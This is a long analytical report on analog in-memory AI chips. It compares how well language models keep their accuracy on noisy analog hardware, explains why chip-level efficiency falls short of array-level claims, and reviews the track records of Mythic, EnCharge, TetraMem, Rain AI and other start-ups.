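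Karfakis and Gupta tested the method in simulation. Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, scored 27.0% with resistive memory and 6-bit output converters one day after programming, barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. The method raised this to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% on digital hardware, and added less than 1% to the number of operations. Smaller language models recovered less. In a re-creation of IBM's test, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.8% with the method, while IBM's specially trained versions scored 79.7% and 45.5%. Most developers would probably accept scores one to three points lower to avoid the retraining.

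NORA, a method from 2025, rescales numbers instead of rotating them. It doesn't deal with drift, and it needs a separate range for each column and input ranges that adapt during use. In simulation, Karfakis and Gupta's method came within 1.6 points of NORA with one fixed setting per array, and beat it when each column also had its own range.

### When the converter is the only problem

*IMC-CLINIC* simulates capacitor arrays whose cells add no noise, but 9-bit converters alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's average on seven tests from 71.6% to 39.7%, even though the inputs had been rotated. Most of the converters' levels covered sums that rarely occur. Karfakis and Gupta probably managed with 6 bits because they fitted the converters' range to the sums each array normally produces.

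*IMC-CLINIC* remedies this by clipping the inputs and weights, typically to between 50% and 70% of their largest values. The resulting values fill more of the array's range, so each converter step represents a smaller difference in the network's units. An algorithm balances this gain against the damage from clipping. It took about six minutes on one GPU and raised the model's average to 64.6%.

In *SMART-AIMC*, also a simulation, Chen and colleagues instead vary the converter's precision. They estimate how much rounding each output would harm the network's predictions, then group the outputs so that the sensitive ones share 12-bit converters and the rest use 9 bits. With 12 bits for 80% of the work, Llama-2-7B scored 65.8%, against 66.6% with 8-bit digital arithmetic. Using fewer 12-bit conversions raised the modelled efficiency from 16.9 to 22.8 TOPS/W, but the score fell to 59.9%.

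The table collects the main language-model results. The tests differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study and model | Hardware | Output converter | Digital score | Analog, no remedy | Analog, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | real chips | not stated | 74.8% | 51.2% | none tried |
| Büchel and colleagues, Phi-3-mini | simulation | 8 bits, with remedy only | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
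| Karfakis and Gupta, Phi-4 | simulation | 6 bits | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |
| *IMC-CLINIC*, Llama-3.1-8B | simulation | 9 bits | 71.6% | 39.7% | 64.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | simulation | 9 and 12 bits | 66.6% | not given | 65.8% |

The remedies therefore look good in simulation. Only one large language model in the table ran on real chips, and it did badly without them.

### Training on analog hardware is harder

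All these results are for inference. Training changes each weight many times by very small amounts, which an analog cell may be unable to record. If a cell has 16 levels between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are 0.13 apart, so a change of 0.001 either disappears or becomes far too large. Many cells also respond more strongly to a pulse that raises their conductance than to one that lowers it, so a rise and a fall that should cancel leave an error.

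Training also sends errors backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, and analog noise affects those calculations too. A noisy sum during training can change the weights used for every later answer, whereas during inference it spoils only one answer. Büchel and colleagues, who work on analog hardware, call such hardware "rather unsuitable for training".

Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, propose a more limited form of training that leaves the original weights fixed in the analog arrays and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Their method saves up small changes until the total is large enough to program into a cell. This could adapt a finished model to a new task, but the original model would still need to be trained, presumably on digital chips. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm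 on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* describes training on a real array of resistive memory, with an algorithm that corrects for offsets in the devices.

### Digital chips benefit from the same tolerance

A network that works with roughly 4-bit precision can also run on a 4-bit digital chip, and Nvidia already sells those. Büchel's team tested this by rounding the weights of their specially trained Phi-3-mini to 4 bits. It scored 66.6% with digital arithmetic, compared with 66.2% with analog noise. SpinQuant, a method designed for digital chips, scored 67.6% with 4-bit weights and no noise-aware training.

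A model that tolerates digital rounding may not tolerate analog noise. When Büchel's team added the simulated noise to the SpinQuant model, its score fell from 67.6% to 43.7%. A developer who has prepared a model for 4-bit digital chips may therefore have to prepare it again for analog ones.

Digital low-precision formats still round and clip inputs and weights, but they avoid the other errors. Small programming errors, drift, read noise and voltage losses normally don't flip a stored bit. Digital chips also usually add the products in registers with plenty of spare bits, so they don't have to round each array's sum.

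The errors that remain in a digital chip are the same on every copy, so a developer can measure them once. *Analog AI* notes that analog errors vary both between chips and between repeats of the same calculation. In the IBM simulations, Phi-3-mini's maths score without noise-aware training had a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten random draws of the programming errors, so two customers could buy the same chip and get noticeably different models. Noise-aware training reduced the deviation to 1.0 point.

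Analog could still win by using less energy at the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculate a sevenfold energy advantage for Llama-2-7B's main matrix multiplications, with an accuracy loss of less than one point. But the digital chip in their comparison uses 8-bit numbers, although they describe 4-bit formats as already mainstream. Cutting only the weights to 4 bits would roughly halve the energy of a digital multiplication. If the rest of the digital chip's energy fell in proportion, the analog advantage would shrink to about 3.5-fold, though the digital model would probably lose some accuracy too.

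## Why does a whole chip deliver less than its analog array?

Chen and colleagues calculated a sevenfold energy advantage for Llama-2-7B, but it covers only the matrix multiplications that their design runs on analog arrays. Analog arithmetic doesn't reduce the energy used by the rest of the chip.

Amdahl's law, which computer designers usually apply to speed, gives the size of this effect. Suppose a share f of a digital chip's energy goes to one part, and a new design makes that part k times as efficient. For every joule the old chip used, the new one uses 1 − f joules in the unchanged parts and f/k in the improved part. The whole chip's efficiency therefore rises by a factor of

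1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

With k = 20, the factor is 1.9 if f is 0.5 and 6.9 if f is 0.9. Even if the improved part used no energy, the factors would be only 2 and 10.

The share f is a share of energy, which can be much smaller than the share of operations. Naveen Verma, chief executive of EnCharge AI, says in Aerospace & Defense Technology's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications* that matrix multiplications make up 95 to 99% of the operations in current AI models. But he adds that much of a chip's power and area goes to other parts.

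### What lies outside the array

The largest job outside the array is usually attention, which relates each new token to the text before it. For every token it has processed, a language model stores two lists of numbers in each block of layers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model multiplies another list, the query, by every stored key to score the relevance of each earlier token, then adds up the values, weighted by those scores. These steps are matrix multiplications, but the set of stored keys and values grows with every token and differs for every user. Chen and colleagues therefore leave these steps to digital multipliers.

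Attention also takes more work as the text gets longer. Each block of Llama-2-7B has about 202 million fixed weights, so each new token needs about 202 million multiply-accumulates (MACs) with those weights. Attention adds 8,192 MACs for every earlier token. In a network of this shape, attention would need as many MACs as the fixed weights after about 25,000 tokens, a length that AI agents often exceed.

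Digital circuits also do several smaller jobs. They normalise each layer's numbers (rescale them to a standard size) and convert them between formats. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and an array has 512 rows, digital circuits add up the partial sums from eight arrays. The chip must also move numbers between the arrays, the digital circuits and several levels of memory, and a control processor has to schedule all of this work.

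Chen's team modelled one block of Llama-2-7B processing a 2,048-token prompt. The energies below follow from the team's reported operation counts and efficiencies, assuming work outside the arrays uses the same energy in both versions.

| Work | Share of operations | Energy, 8-bit digital (millijoules) | Energy, analog (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications with fixed weights | 92% | 343 | 49 |
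| Attention, normalisation and the rest | 8% | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 100% | 398 | 104 |

Here f is 0.86 and k is 7, so the whole block becomes 3.8 times as efficient. In the analog version, more than half the energy goes to 8% of the operations. Even if the arrays used no energy, the gain would be only 7.2 times. The digital version is the same modelled chip with digital multipliers in place of the arrays. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't represent an optimised commercial product, so an optimised digital chip might narrow the gap further.

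### From 150 to 24 TOPS/W

EnCharge AI's first product, the EN100, shows how much efficiency a real design can lose between the array and the card. It uses capacitor arrays, and one version fits on an M.2 card, a plug-in format about the size of a stick of chewing gum that many laptops accept. The published efficiency depends on how much of the product it covers:

- Verma cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication, from chips that the company has publicly reported.
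- EnCharge AI's *EN100*, the product page, gives up to 40 TOPS/W for the processor cores at 8 bits.
- The whole card does 200 trillion operations per second on up to 8.25 watts, which Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, works out to about 24 TOPS/W.

At 150 TOPS/W, the multiplications would draw 1.3 of the card's 8.25 watts. At 40 TOPS/W, the cores as a whole would draw 5 watts, leaving about 3 watts for external memory and everything else on the card. This breakdown is rough because the three figures may come from different operating conditions, and Peddie notes that EnCharge doesn't state the number format behind the 200 TOPS.

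If the breakdown is about right, better arrays would now raise the card's efficiency only a little. In the talk *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, EnCharge's chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan (2025), projected 375 TOPS/W for the multiplications with more advanced manufacturing. If nothing else improved, that would save 0.8 watts and raise the card's efficiency by 11%, to about 27 TOPS/W. The digital parts would presumably improve too, but then much of the gain would come from digital scaling. Gopalakrishnan listed memory and communication alongside computing as bottlenecks for the next ten years.

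Two digital products of similar size, the Metis M.2 Max and the Hailo-10H, show roughly what the EN100 has to beat. Moyer's *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* describes the Metis M.2 Max as a digital in-memory design. The ratings for the Metis card come from Axelera AI's *Metis M.2 Max AI Accelerator Card Datasheet* (2026), and Hailo publishes those for the Hailo-10H.

| Card | Arithmetic | Peak TOPS | Power (watts) | TOPS/W |
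|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100 | analog | 200 | up to 8.25 | 24 |
| Axelera Metis M.2 Max | digital | 214 | 11 (default maximum) | 19 |
| Hailo-10H | digital | 20 at 8 bits, 40 at 4 bits | 2.5 (typical) | 8 or 16 |

The EN100 is about 1.25 times as efficient as the Metis card, but Verma says the analog arrays are 15 to 30 times as efficient as the best digital technology. If digital efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, digital chips would close a 1.25-fold gap in about ten months. EnCharge AI's launch announcement claimed up to about 20 times the performance per watt of competing products, but didn't name the products or the workloads. These are all peak ratings, so tests on real networks could change which chip ranks higher.

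### Waiting for the weights

When the EN100 generates text, memory bandwidth limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The M.2 card has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read up to 68 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes up 7 gigabytes, and the chip has to read every weight for each token it generates. Peddie calculates that this limits the card to roughly 10 tokens per second. A larger EnCharge card has four of the chips and reads 272 gigabytes per second, which limits a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits to about 8 tokens per second. Both limits are calculated from published specifications, and EnCharge had released no language-model benchmark by November 2026.

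At 10 tokens per second, the 7-billion-weight model needs about 0.14 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the chip's rating. To keep its arrays busy, the chip would have to use each weight about 1,500 times per fetch. It can do this while reading a long prompt, because all the tokens are available at once and each weight applies to all of them. Image networks also reuse each weight at many positions in the picture. But when the model writes an answer for one user, each token depends on the one before, so the chip uses each weight only once per fetch.

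Axelera's experience supports this explanation. The Metis M.2 Max has the same type of chip as an earlier card but twice the memory bandwidth. *Axelera AI Unveils the Metis M.2 Max* reports the company's claim that this doubled the speed of language models but made image networks only a third faster.

A comparison with the Hailo-10H suggests that the EN100 may have no efficiency lead in generating text. According to All About Circuits, Hailo says its chip generates 10 tokens per second with 2-billion-weight models, or 4 tokens per joule at its typical power. The EN100's bandwidth would limit such a model to 34 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, which is also about 4 tokens per joule if the card draws its full 8.25 watts. But the card would probably draw less with its arrays mostly idle, and 4-bit weights would double the token limit, so the EN100 could still be more efficient.

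Fetching weights takes most of the energy as well as most of the time. Chen and colleagues assume that reading high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in data centres, takes 3.97 picojoules per bit, or 31.8 picojoules for an 8-bit weight. In their model, one MAC takes about 0.12 picojoules on the analog design and 0.83 on the digital one, including on-chip overheads. If the chip uses each fetched weight only once, the totals rise to 31.9 and 32.6 picojoules, and the analog design's advantage shrinks from sevenfold to 2%.

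### Streaming the weights or keeping them

EnCharge chose to stream weights through its arrays, loading some, using them and replacing them with others, much as a digital tensor core does. Gopalakrishnan describes the design as optimised for computing rather than storage. Streaming lets the chip run any model that fits in its external memory, including models that didn't exist when EnCharge designed it. But it gives up much of the benefit of in-memory computing, because each weight must still cross the chip's slowest and most energy-intensive connection to reach the array.

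The alternative is to give every weight its own place in an array and leave it there. Ordinary on-chip memory cells take up too much silicon for this, and capacitor cells are even larger. In TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the ordinary memory cells alone for 7 billion 8-bit weights would cover nearly 1,200 square millimetres, while the largest chip that standard equipment can print is about 860 square millimetres.

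Denser memory helps, but not enough for a large language model. *MXFormer* (2026) proposes a chip that holds up to hundreds of millions of weights in charge-trap transistors, which store a value as trapped charge. It does attention digitally and suits a fixed model with short inputs. The start-up TetraMem uses resistive memory. Its MLX300 holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, according to Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. At that capacity, storing every weight would take:

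- 110 chips for a model with 7 billion weights
- about 1,100 chips for 70 billion
- about 15,600 chips for a trillion

TetraMem doesn't propose this, and intends the chip for audio, vision and small language models. Still, a machine with 110 such chips would move very little data, because only about 4,000 numbers per token have to pass from one block of the model to the next. The 202 million weights in each block stay in place.

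However, most of the chips would be idle with one user, because a token goes through the blocks in order and each block fills three or four chips. About 3% of the machine would be working at any moment, though the buyer would have paid for all of it. Enough users could keep every block busy with a different token, but a digital machine would also become much more efficient with that many users.

### Many users or one battery

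A data centre can use each fetched weight for many users at once. The chip batches the latest token from each user's conversation, fetches a weight, and multiplies it by the matching number for every user before fetching the next. With 256 users, the 32 picojoules needed to fetch a weight are shared across 256 MACs, or about 0.12 picojoules per MAC.

The table combines this with the energies from Chen's model to compare both kinds of analog chip with a digital chip that streams its weights. It covers only the fixed-weight multiplications and leaves out the energy for writing weights into the arrays. For arrays that keep their weights, it uses the efficiency of Chen's capacitor arrays, which may overstate the efficiency of denser memories.

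| Users in a batch | Digital energy per MAC (picojoules) | Lead of analog that streams weights | Lead of analog that keeps weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6 | 1.02 | 270 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 23 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 8 |

Batching removes most of the advantage of keeping weights in place, but it helps an analog chip that streams its weights, because arithmetic becomes a larger share of the energy used. With very large batches, the overall energy advantage of both analog designs is roughly the sevenfold lead they have in arithmetic. That lead would be smaller against a 4-bit digital chip.

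Xu and colleagues note that larger batches can make users wait longer, and that each active request needs memory for its stored context. This context consists of keys and values, which, unlike the weights, are separate for each user. At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B stores about 260 kilobytes per token, so a 4,000-token conversation takes up about a gigabyte, and the chip has to read all of it to generate each new token.

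Reading that gigabyte takes about 33 millijoules by Chen's figure for memory, while the digital arithmetic with the weights takes 6. Analog arrays can reduce only the energy used for that arithmetic. In a batch of 256 such conversations, making the arithmetic seven times as efficient would make the whole system only about 1.14 times as efficient. Many newer models store less for each token of context, and with a quarter as much, the system would be about 1.5 times as efficient. A data centre can get gains of that size from software or a new digital chip, without adapting its models to analog errors.

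A small device usually has one user, so it can't reuse each fetched weight across a batch of inputs. It may also run on a battery, which gives its owner more reason to pay for efficiency. Peddie gives the example of robots, in which more efficient computing also allows a smaller battery and less cooling. Resistive memory has the further advantage of keeping its contents without power. Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge* describes an earlier TetraMem chip as suited to small voice and vision models in always-on devices. A voice device could switch off its arrays between sounds and restart without reloading the weights.

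A network small enough for one of these chips may also fit on a digital one. The MLX300's 64 million 4-bit weights take up 32 megabytes. Ordinary memory cells for that much data would cover about 5 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process, so a digital chip could also store all the weights on the chip. Its main disadvantages compared with analog would then be its arithmetic and the current its memory leaks while switched on.

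Some small vision networks are also a poor match for large arrays because they use depthwise layers, in which each output typically combines only nine inputs. In a column with 512 rows, 503 would be unused, but the converter at the bottom would use as much energy as for a full column. Sun and colleagues found that small digital arrays beat analog ones on these layers.

Analog therefore has its best chance in a battery-powered device whose network fills the arrays, fits on the chip, and would take up too much area or leak too much power if stored in ordinary memory. TetraMem's MLX300 is a candidate, with a target of 50 to 80 TOPS/W. TetraMem had only just sent the design for manufacture in October 2026, so that figure had not yet been measured.

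## What has happened to the companies building analog chips for ordinary neural networks?

Mike Henry and Dave Fick founded Mythic in 2012 to do a neural network's arithmetic inside flash memory. The company has launched two analog chips, run out of money, and then raised $125 million on a claim ten times as large as its first. It has a fuller public record than its analog competitors, so its promises are the easiest to compare with its products.

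### Mythic's first tenfold claim

Mythic's chips multiply the same way Intel's ETANN did, storing each weight as charge in a flash cell. The cells are dense enough for the chip to hold a whole image network without external memory. Henry wrote in Mythic's *The Era of Analog Compute has Arrived!* that this combination used a tenth of the power of digital chips and cost a twentieth as much. The first design held 113 million weights and needed more than 27,000 converters, 500 to 1,000 times as many as a typical analog product. Mythic's engineers had to make the converters tiny, accurate to 8 bits, and quick to test in a factory. Henry recalled that many industry experts had told them it would never work.

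The chip did work, and Mythic unveiled it as the M1108 in November 2020. Hertz (2020) reported in *Analog Power at the Size of Digital* that it processed 870 images per second on 4 watts when running ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. Henry had forecast 900 to 1,000 images per second on 3 watts, so the chip was about a third less efficient than planned.

Mythic compared the M1108 with Nvidia's Xavier AGX, a digital module for robots and cars. Hailo, an Israeli company with a specialised digital chip, had already compared its chip with the same module on the same network (Hailo 2019). The last row of the table uses a later rating from Hailo's *The World’s Best Performing AI Processor for Edge Devices*.

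| Chip | Arithmetic | Images per second | Power (watts) | Images per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Xavier AGX | digital | 656 | 32 | 21 |
| Mythic M1108 | analog | 870 | 4 | 218 |
| Hailo-8, 2019 | digital | 672 | 1.67 | 402 |
| Hailo-8, later rating | digital | 1,372 | 3.6 | 381 |

Mythic's tenfold claim was therefore true in comparison with Nvidia's module. But the Hailo-8 was almost twice as efficient as the M1108, and selected customers were testing it 18 months before Mythic's launch. All these figures come from the vendors. Hailo called its 2019 results preliminary, but the later rating is close to them. ETANN had the same problem in 1989. It had a huge lead over a general-purpose processor but almost none over a specialised digital chip.

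Mythic got this result with a 40-nanometre process, older than the one Nvidia had used in 2012. Analog arithmetic probably made up for several generations of manufacturing technology. That was an achievement, but someone choosing a chip for a security camera had no reason to pay for it.

### Out of cash before revenue

In May 2021 Mythic raised $70 million, bringing its total funding to $165.2 million. According to AIwire's *With $70M in New Series C Funding, Mythic AI Plans Mass Production* (2021), the company had sent out only samples, had announced no customers, and had reported no sales revenue in nine years. Digital start-ups were raising far more. In the previous month or so, Groq had announced a $300 million round and SambaNova one of $676 million.

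A month later Mythic (2021) introduced a smaller chip, the M1076, which at best did 25 trillion operations per second on 3 watts, or 8.3 TOPS/W. The company again claimed that its chip used up to ten times less power than a typical GPU or system-on-chip. Hailo rates the Hailo-8 at 26 trillion operations per second and a typical power of 2.5 watts, or 10.4 TOPS/W.

By November 2022 Mythic had run out of cash. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) quoted its head of engineering, Ty Garibay, who wrote that it "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue". The $70 million had lasted 18 months, so the company had been spending at least $3.9 million a month.

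Investors rescued Mythic in March 2023 with $13 million, which would have lasted little more than three months at its earlier rate of spending. Fick became chief executive and cut the company to a small team working on the analog technology. Mythic (2023) described the M1076 as ten times more cost- and power-efficient than digital solutions and said the chip was already shipping to customers such as Lockheed Martin. Garibay's remark about revenue suggests that any earlier shipments were small.

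Mythic also promised a successor, the M2000 series, and planned to hire more people in 2024 as it neared production. Its next chip, Vanguard M2, is now due in 2027.

### From ten times to a hundred

Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive business, became Mythic's chief executive in June 2024. In December 2025, Mythic announced a $125 million funding round led by the venture firm DCVC, with Honda and Lockheed Martin among the investors (Mythic, 2025). Together with the $178 million Mythic reported in 2023, that brings its reported funding to about $303 million.

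Mythic made much larger claims when it raised the money. It said its current architecture achieves 120 TOPS/W, 100 times the efficiency of the best GPUs "including memory transfers". It also said that one MAC takes 17 femtojoules, a thousandth of what a GPU uses.

The 17 femtojoules per MAC and the 120 TOPS/W are probably the same measurement, since 17 femtojoules works out to 118 TOPS/W at two operations per MAC. If so, the 120 TOPS/W covers the multiplications and little else on the chip. Mythic rates the M1, the chip it sells now, at 25 trillion operations per second on 3 to 4 watts, which is 6 to 8 TOPS/W. The 120 TOPS/W figure is 14 to 19 times higher, a bigger gap than the one between EnCharge's array and its card.

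In *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall*, DCVC says the efficiency figures were measured and "validated in production silicon". This could be true of the arrays, but it can't be true of the whole M1 at its rated speed and power.

Mythic's comparison also implies a GPU less efficient than Nvidia's ratings. If 120 TOPS/W is 100 times better than a GPU, the GPU achieves 1.2 TOPS/W. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 2.8 with 8-bit numbers, and the B300, the best Nvidia GPU on sale when Mythic made the claim, is rated at 12.7 with 4-bit numbers. Mythic's figure is 43 times the H100's rating and about nine times the B300's, and the GPU ratings cover a whole chip with its memory.

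A GPU would have to use 17 picojoules per MAC for Mythic's thousandfold claim to hold. In Chen's model of weight fetching, a digital chip uses that much if it fetches each weight from external memory and applies it for only two users. With 256 users it uses 0.95 picojoules, and the claimed advantage falls from 1,000 times to 56 times, even if Mythic's chip uses no energy outside its arrays. Mythic's claim is therefore closer to the truth for a single robot or car than for a busy data centre.

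Mythic makes its boldest claims about data centres. Citing internal benchmarks, it claimed up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs on models with a trillion weights, and up to 80 times lower cost per token. Its page for Vanguard gives the advantage as 175 to 1,900 times. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, so the result must depend heavily on the assumptions.

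Vanguard isn't available yet, so nobody can have measured this on a finished system. Each of Vanguard's analog dies has 30 million cells, so a trillion weights, at one weight per cell, would take more than 33,000 dies.

### Buying a digital company

Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors, in January 2026, according to Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, and announced the purchase on 19 May (Mythic, 2026). Taylor Wessing (2026), the law firm that advised Mythic in Germany, says Mythic paid in cash and shares and the German authorities reviewed the deal. Videantis had about 20 employees when it was making its own test chips, but other companies had built its designs into more than 25 million chips, many of them for car cameras.

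Ozcelik explained the purchase in an interview with Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*. He said that analog hardware can currently only multiply matrices, which is 95% of the problem, and that the other 5% must not waste the energy saved. If the 5% is a share of energy, then by Amdahl's law the whole system would become only 20 times as efficient even if the other 95% used no energy. To reach 100-fold, the digital part would also have to become at least five times as efficient. In Chen's model of Llama-2-7B, the limit was only about sevenfold.

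Vanguard will therefore have two dies, an analog one that uses 28-nanometre flash technology and a digital one that uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process for cars. Mythic can keep moving the digital die to better manufacturing processes, but progress on the analog die depends on how far somebody develops embedded flash.

Honda is Mythic's most prominent partner. In February 2026 Mythic (2026) announced that Honda's research subsidiary would license its technology and develop a car chip with it for the late 2020s or early 2030s. But Honda told WardsAuto that the project is research into later technology, separate from the digital chip it is developing with Renesas. Honda (2025) set a target for the Renesas chip of 2,000 trillion operations per second and 20 TOPS/W, for cars due in the late 2020s. If Renesas meets the target, Honda will have a digital chip two to three times as efficient as Mythic's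 M1 before the analog one is ready. Still, Honda's investment and licence show that a large customer thinks analog is worth investing in.

### Rain AI

Rain AI, founded in 2017, wanted to build low-power in-memory hardware for both training and inference. Sam Altman invested in 2018. A year later OpenAI, which Altman runs, signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips. According to The Information, the deal depended on a successful pilot, and OpenAI never bought any chips.

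Rain began with brain-inspired analog circuits, but by 2024 it was promoting digital in-memory computing instead. It then tried to raise $150 million at a valuation of about $600 million. AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles* reports that the round collapsed and that Rain sought a $3 million loan while it looked for a buyer. An anonymous source in the article called the founders good engineers but poor salesmen.

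No one bought Rain. OpenAI considered acquiring it but bought only some of its patents, and almost all the employees left. Rain failed after eight years without a chip that its best-connected customer would buy. Its failure is weak evidence about analog arithmetic because it had already moved towards digital circuits, though that move suggests its engineers had found analog hard to turn into a product.

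### Syntiant and the photonic companies

Syntiant, a Californian company founded in 2017, also planned to compute in analog flash arrays. It instead brought to market digital chips that listen for spoken commands in battery-powered devices and keep the weights in ordinary on-chip memory. Small always-on networks are among the best uses for analog, so Syntiant's case is more worrying for analog designers than Rain's. The networks fit on a digital chip, which removed most of analog's advantage.

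Photonic computing companies use light instead of current. A modulator sets the brightness of a beam to represent an input, an adjustable optical element scales that brightness by a weight, and a detector adds the beams together. Lightmatter, founded in 2017 by three people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a photonic processor called Envise but later shifted its business to Passage, which uses light to carry data between ordinary digital chips. Lightelligence, which has roots at the same university, also turned to optical links.

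Lightmatter continued the research. In *Nature* in 2025, its engineers described a photonic processor that ran real image and language networks with near-normal accuracy. The company said the processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100. The electronics around the light used 98% of the power.

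An optical link is an easier product than an optical multiplier because its detector only has to distinguish a few brightness levels, often just light from dark. A multiplier has to preserve fine differences in brightness, and it needs a precise converter. Links also complement GPUs, so a company selling them benefits when Nvidia grows instead of competing with it.

### EnCharge, TetraMem and Aspinity

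EnCharge AI came out of Naveen Verma's laboratory at Princeton, after about five years of university research funded by the US defence department and its research agency, DARPA. It announced the EN100 in May 2025. Peddie found that by November 2026 EnCharge had published no price, shipping date, customer name or benchmark, though it had filled one round of early access and opened a second. It reports more than $144 million in funding and has announced no new round since February 2025. Mythic had raised a similar amount when it ran out of cash. EnCharge won't necessarily do the same, but 18 months is a long time to go without published sales after an announcement.

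TetraMem is at an earlier stage. Peddie reports that its MLX200, made with 22-nanometre technology, has passed tests in silicon, while the newer MLX300 has only gone to manufacture. TetraMem also built a research chip with the memory maker SK hynix and the University of Southern California. The chip's energy efficiency was promising, but Shilov (2026) notes in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* that the partners did not demonstrate the chip's full potential. A large memory maker could still help a great deal, because resistive cells vary too much for most uses and improving them requires a factory.

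Aspinity has a more modest aim. Its AML100 chip analyses a sensor's signal with analog circuits and wakes a more powerful processor if it detects something relevant. This avoids the usual problem of converting between analog and digital signals, because the chip's input is already analog and its output can be a simple wake-up signal. Moyer, in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability*, puts the company's funding at $19 million.

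| Company | Claim or plan | Date | Product | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, first chips | up to 10 times less power than digital | 2020–21 | M1108 samples, M1076 | out of cash in November 2022, rescued in 2023 |
| Mythic, rebuilt | 100 times a GPU's efficiency | 2025 | still sells a first-generation chip | $125 million raised, next chip due in 2027 |
| Rain AI | training and inference in memory | 2017 | none sold to OpenAI | all but closed, some patents sold |
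| Syntiant | analog flash arrays | 2017 | digital speech chips | moved to digital |
| Lightmatter | matrix arithmetic with light | 2017 | optical links | moved to links |
| EnCharge AI | up to about 20 times the performance per watt of rivals | 2025 | EN100, early access | no announced customers or volume sales |
| TetraMem | 50 to 80 TOPS/W | 2026 | MLX200 tested, MLX300 in manufacture | too early to judge |

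### What does the count prove?

Rain failed, and Syntiant and Lightmatter moved to other products, so all three have lost by the definition used for earlier analog companies. Mythic came close to losing, and the outcome for EnCharge and TetraMem is still undecided. No company in the table has published evidence of selling an analog AI chip in large numbers.

All three settled cases are losses, but that count alone is weak evidence against analog, because start-ups often fail or change their product. If half of all AI-chip start-ups do so, three companies picked at random would all do so one time in eight. If 80% do, it would happen about half the time. The settled cases are also biased towards failure, because a company can run out of money faster than it can build a lasting business.

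A proper failure rate for digital start-ups would require the outcome of every company in Peddie's count of more than 100, including the ones that closed quietly. The better-known digital companies have had mixed results:

- Intel bought Nervana and cancelled its chips, and very few reached users.
- Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia and lost its founder to it.
- Microchip has bought Hailo, according to Peddie (2026), in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*.
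- Analog Devices is paying $1.35 billion in cash for Alif, whose chips already ship in volume, as Peddie (2026), in *ADI buys Alif’s AI-native microcontrollers*, reports.
- NeuReality is being sold for an undisclosed sum to another hardware start-up, Unconventional AI, according to Nellis (2026), in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*.
- Cerebras has its contract with OpenAI, and Axelera is shipping its second chip.

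Few of these digital companies have stayed independent and grown large, so digital circuits don't guarantee success either. But unlike the analog companies, several shipped products in quantity, and some earned their investors a good return. Digital companies also had more money. By the spring of 2021, SambaNova had raised over $1 billion, six times as much as Mythic.

Two of the buyers, Analog Devices and Microchip, could probably have bought an analog AI start-up for less. Analog Devices has more experience with analog circuits than almost any other company, yet it chose digital processors to sit beside its sensors and converters. Microchip owns the company that licenses flash cells to Mythic, as Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* describes, and it now also owns the digital rival that beat Mythic's first chip.

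### Physics, timing or money?

Analog arithmetic did not fail outright in any of these cases. The M1108 ran ResNet-50, and Lightmatter's processor ran language models. Physics still limited the chips, because the converters and digital circuits they needed took away much of the advantage of analog multiplication, and in Lightmatter's published processor they left no efficiency advantage.

Timing explains more of Mythic's first failure. The company took eight years to unveil a product. If digital efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, a tenfold lead in 2012 shrinks to 1.2 times by 2020. Part of the delay came from using analog, because Mythic had to invent a new converter and a way to test 27,000 of them, which a digital company doesn't have to do. But Hailo needed only two years from founding to first samples, and Mythic would have faced weaker digital competition if it had launched in 2016.

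Mythic and Rain both failed immediately because they ran short of money, but this explains little, since investors usually stop funding a company that has no customers. Mythic may also have been unlucky, because it needed more money in a year when investors had become cautious. Some of the same investors came back for its later $125 million round, which supports this reading. Rain never had a product that customers had tested and wanted, so more money might only have delayed its end.

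### Why founders and investors think this attempt is different

Ozcelik's main argument is that energy now limits AI, so customers will pay for efficiency they could ignore before. Where electricity is scarce, this is the strongest of the reasons, but it also favours efficient digital chips.

The technical reasons are more mixed. Mythic points to the maturity of its flash cells, of which manufacturers have shipped 150 billion. Steve Jurvetson, an early investor, says Mythic can do an 8-bit multiplication and addition in one transistor. Both advantages come from the flash approach Mythic used in its first chips, so they can't explain why a second attempt should go better. The digital half isn't entirely new either, since every tile of the M1108 had its own digital processor and vector unit. But Videantis gives Mythic a much stronger digital design that car makers already trust.

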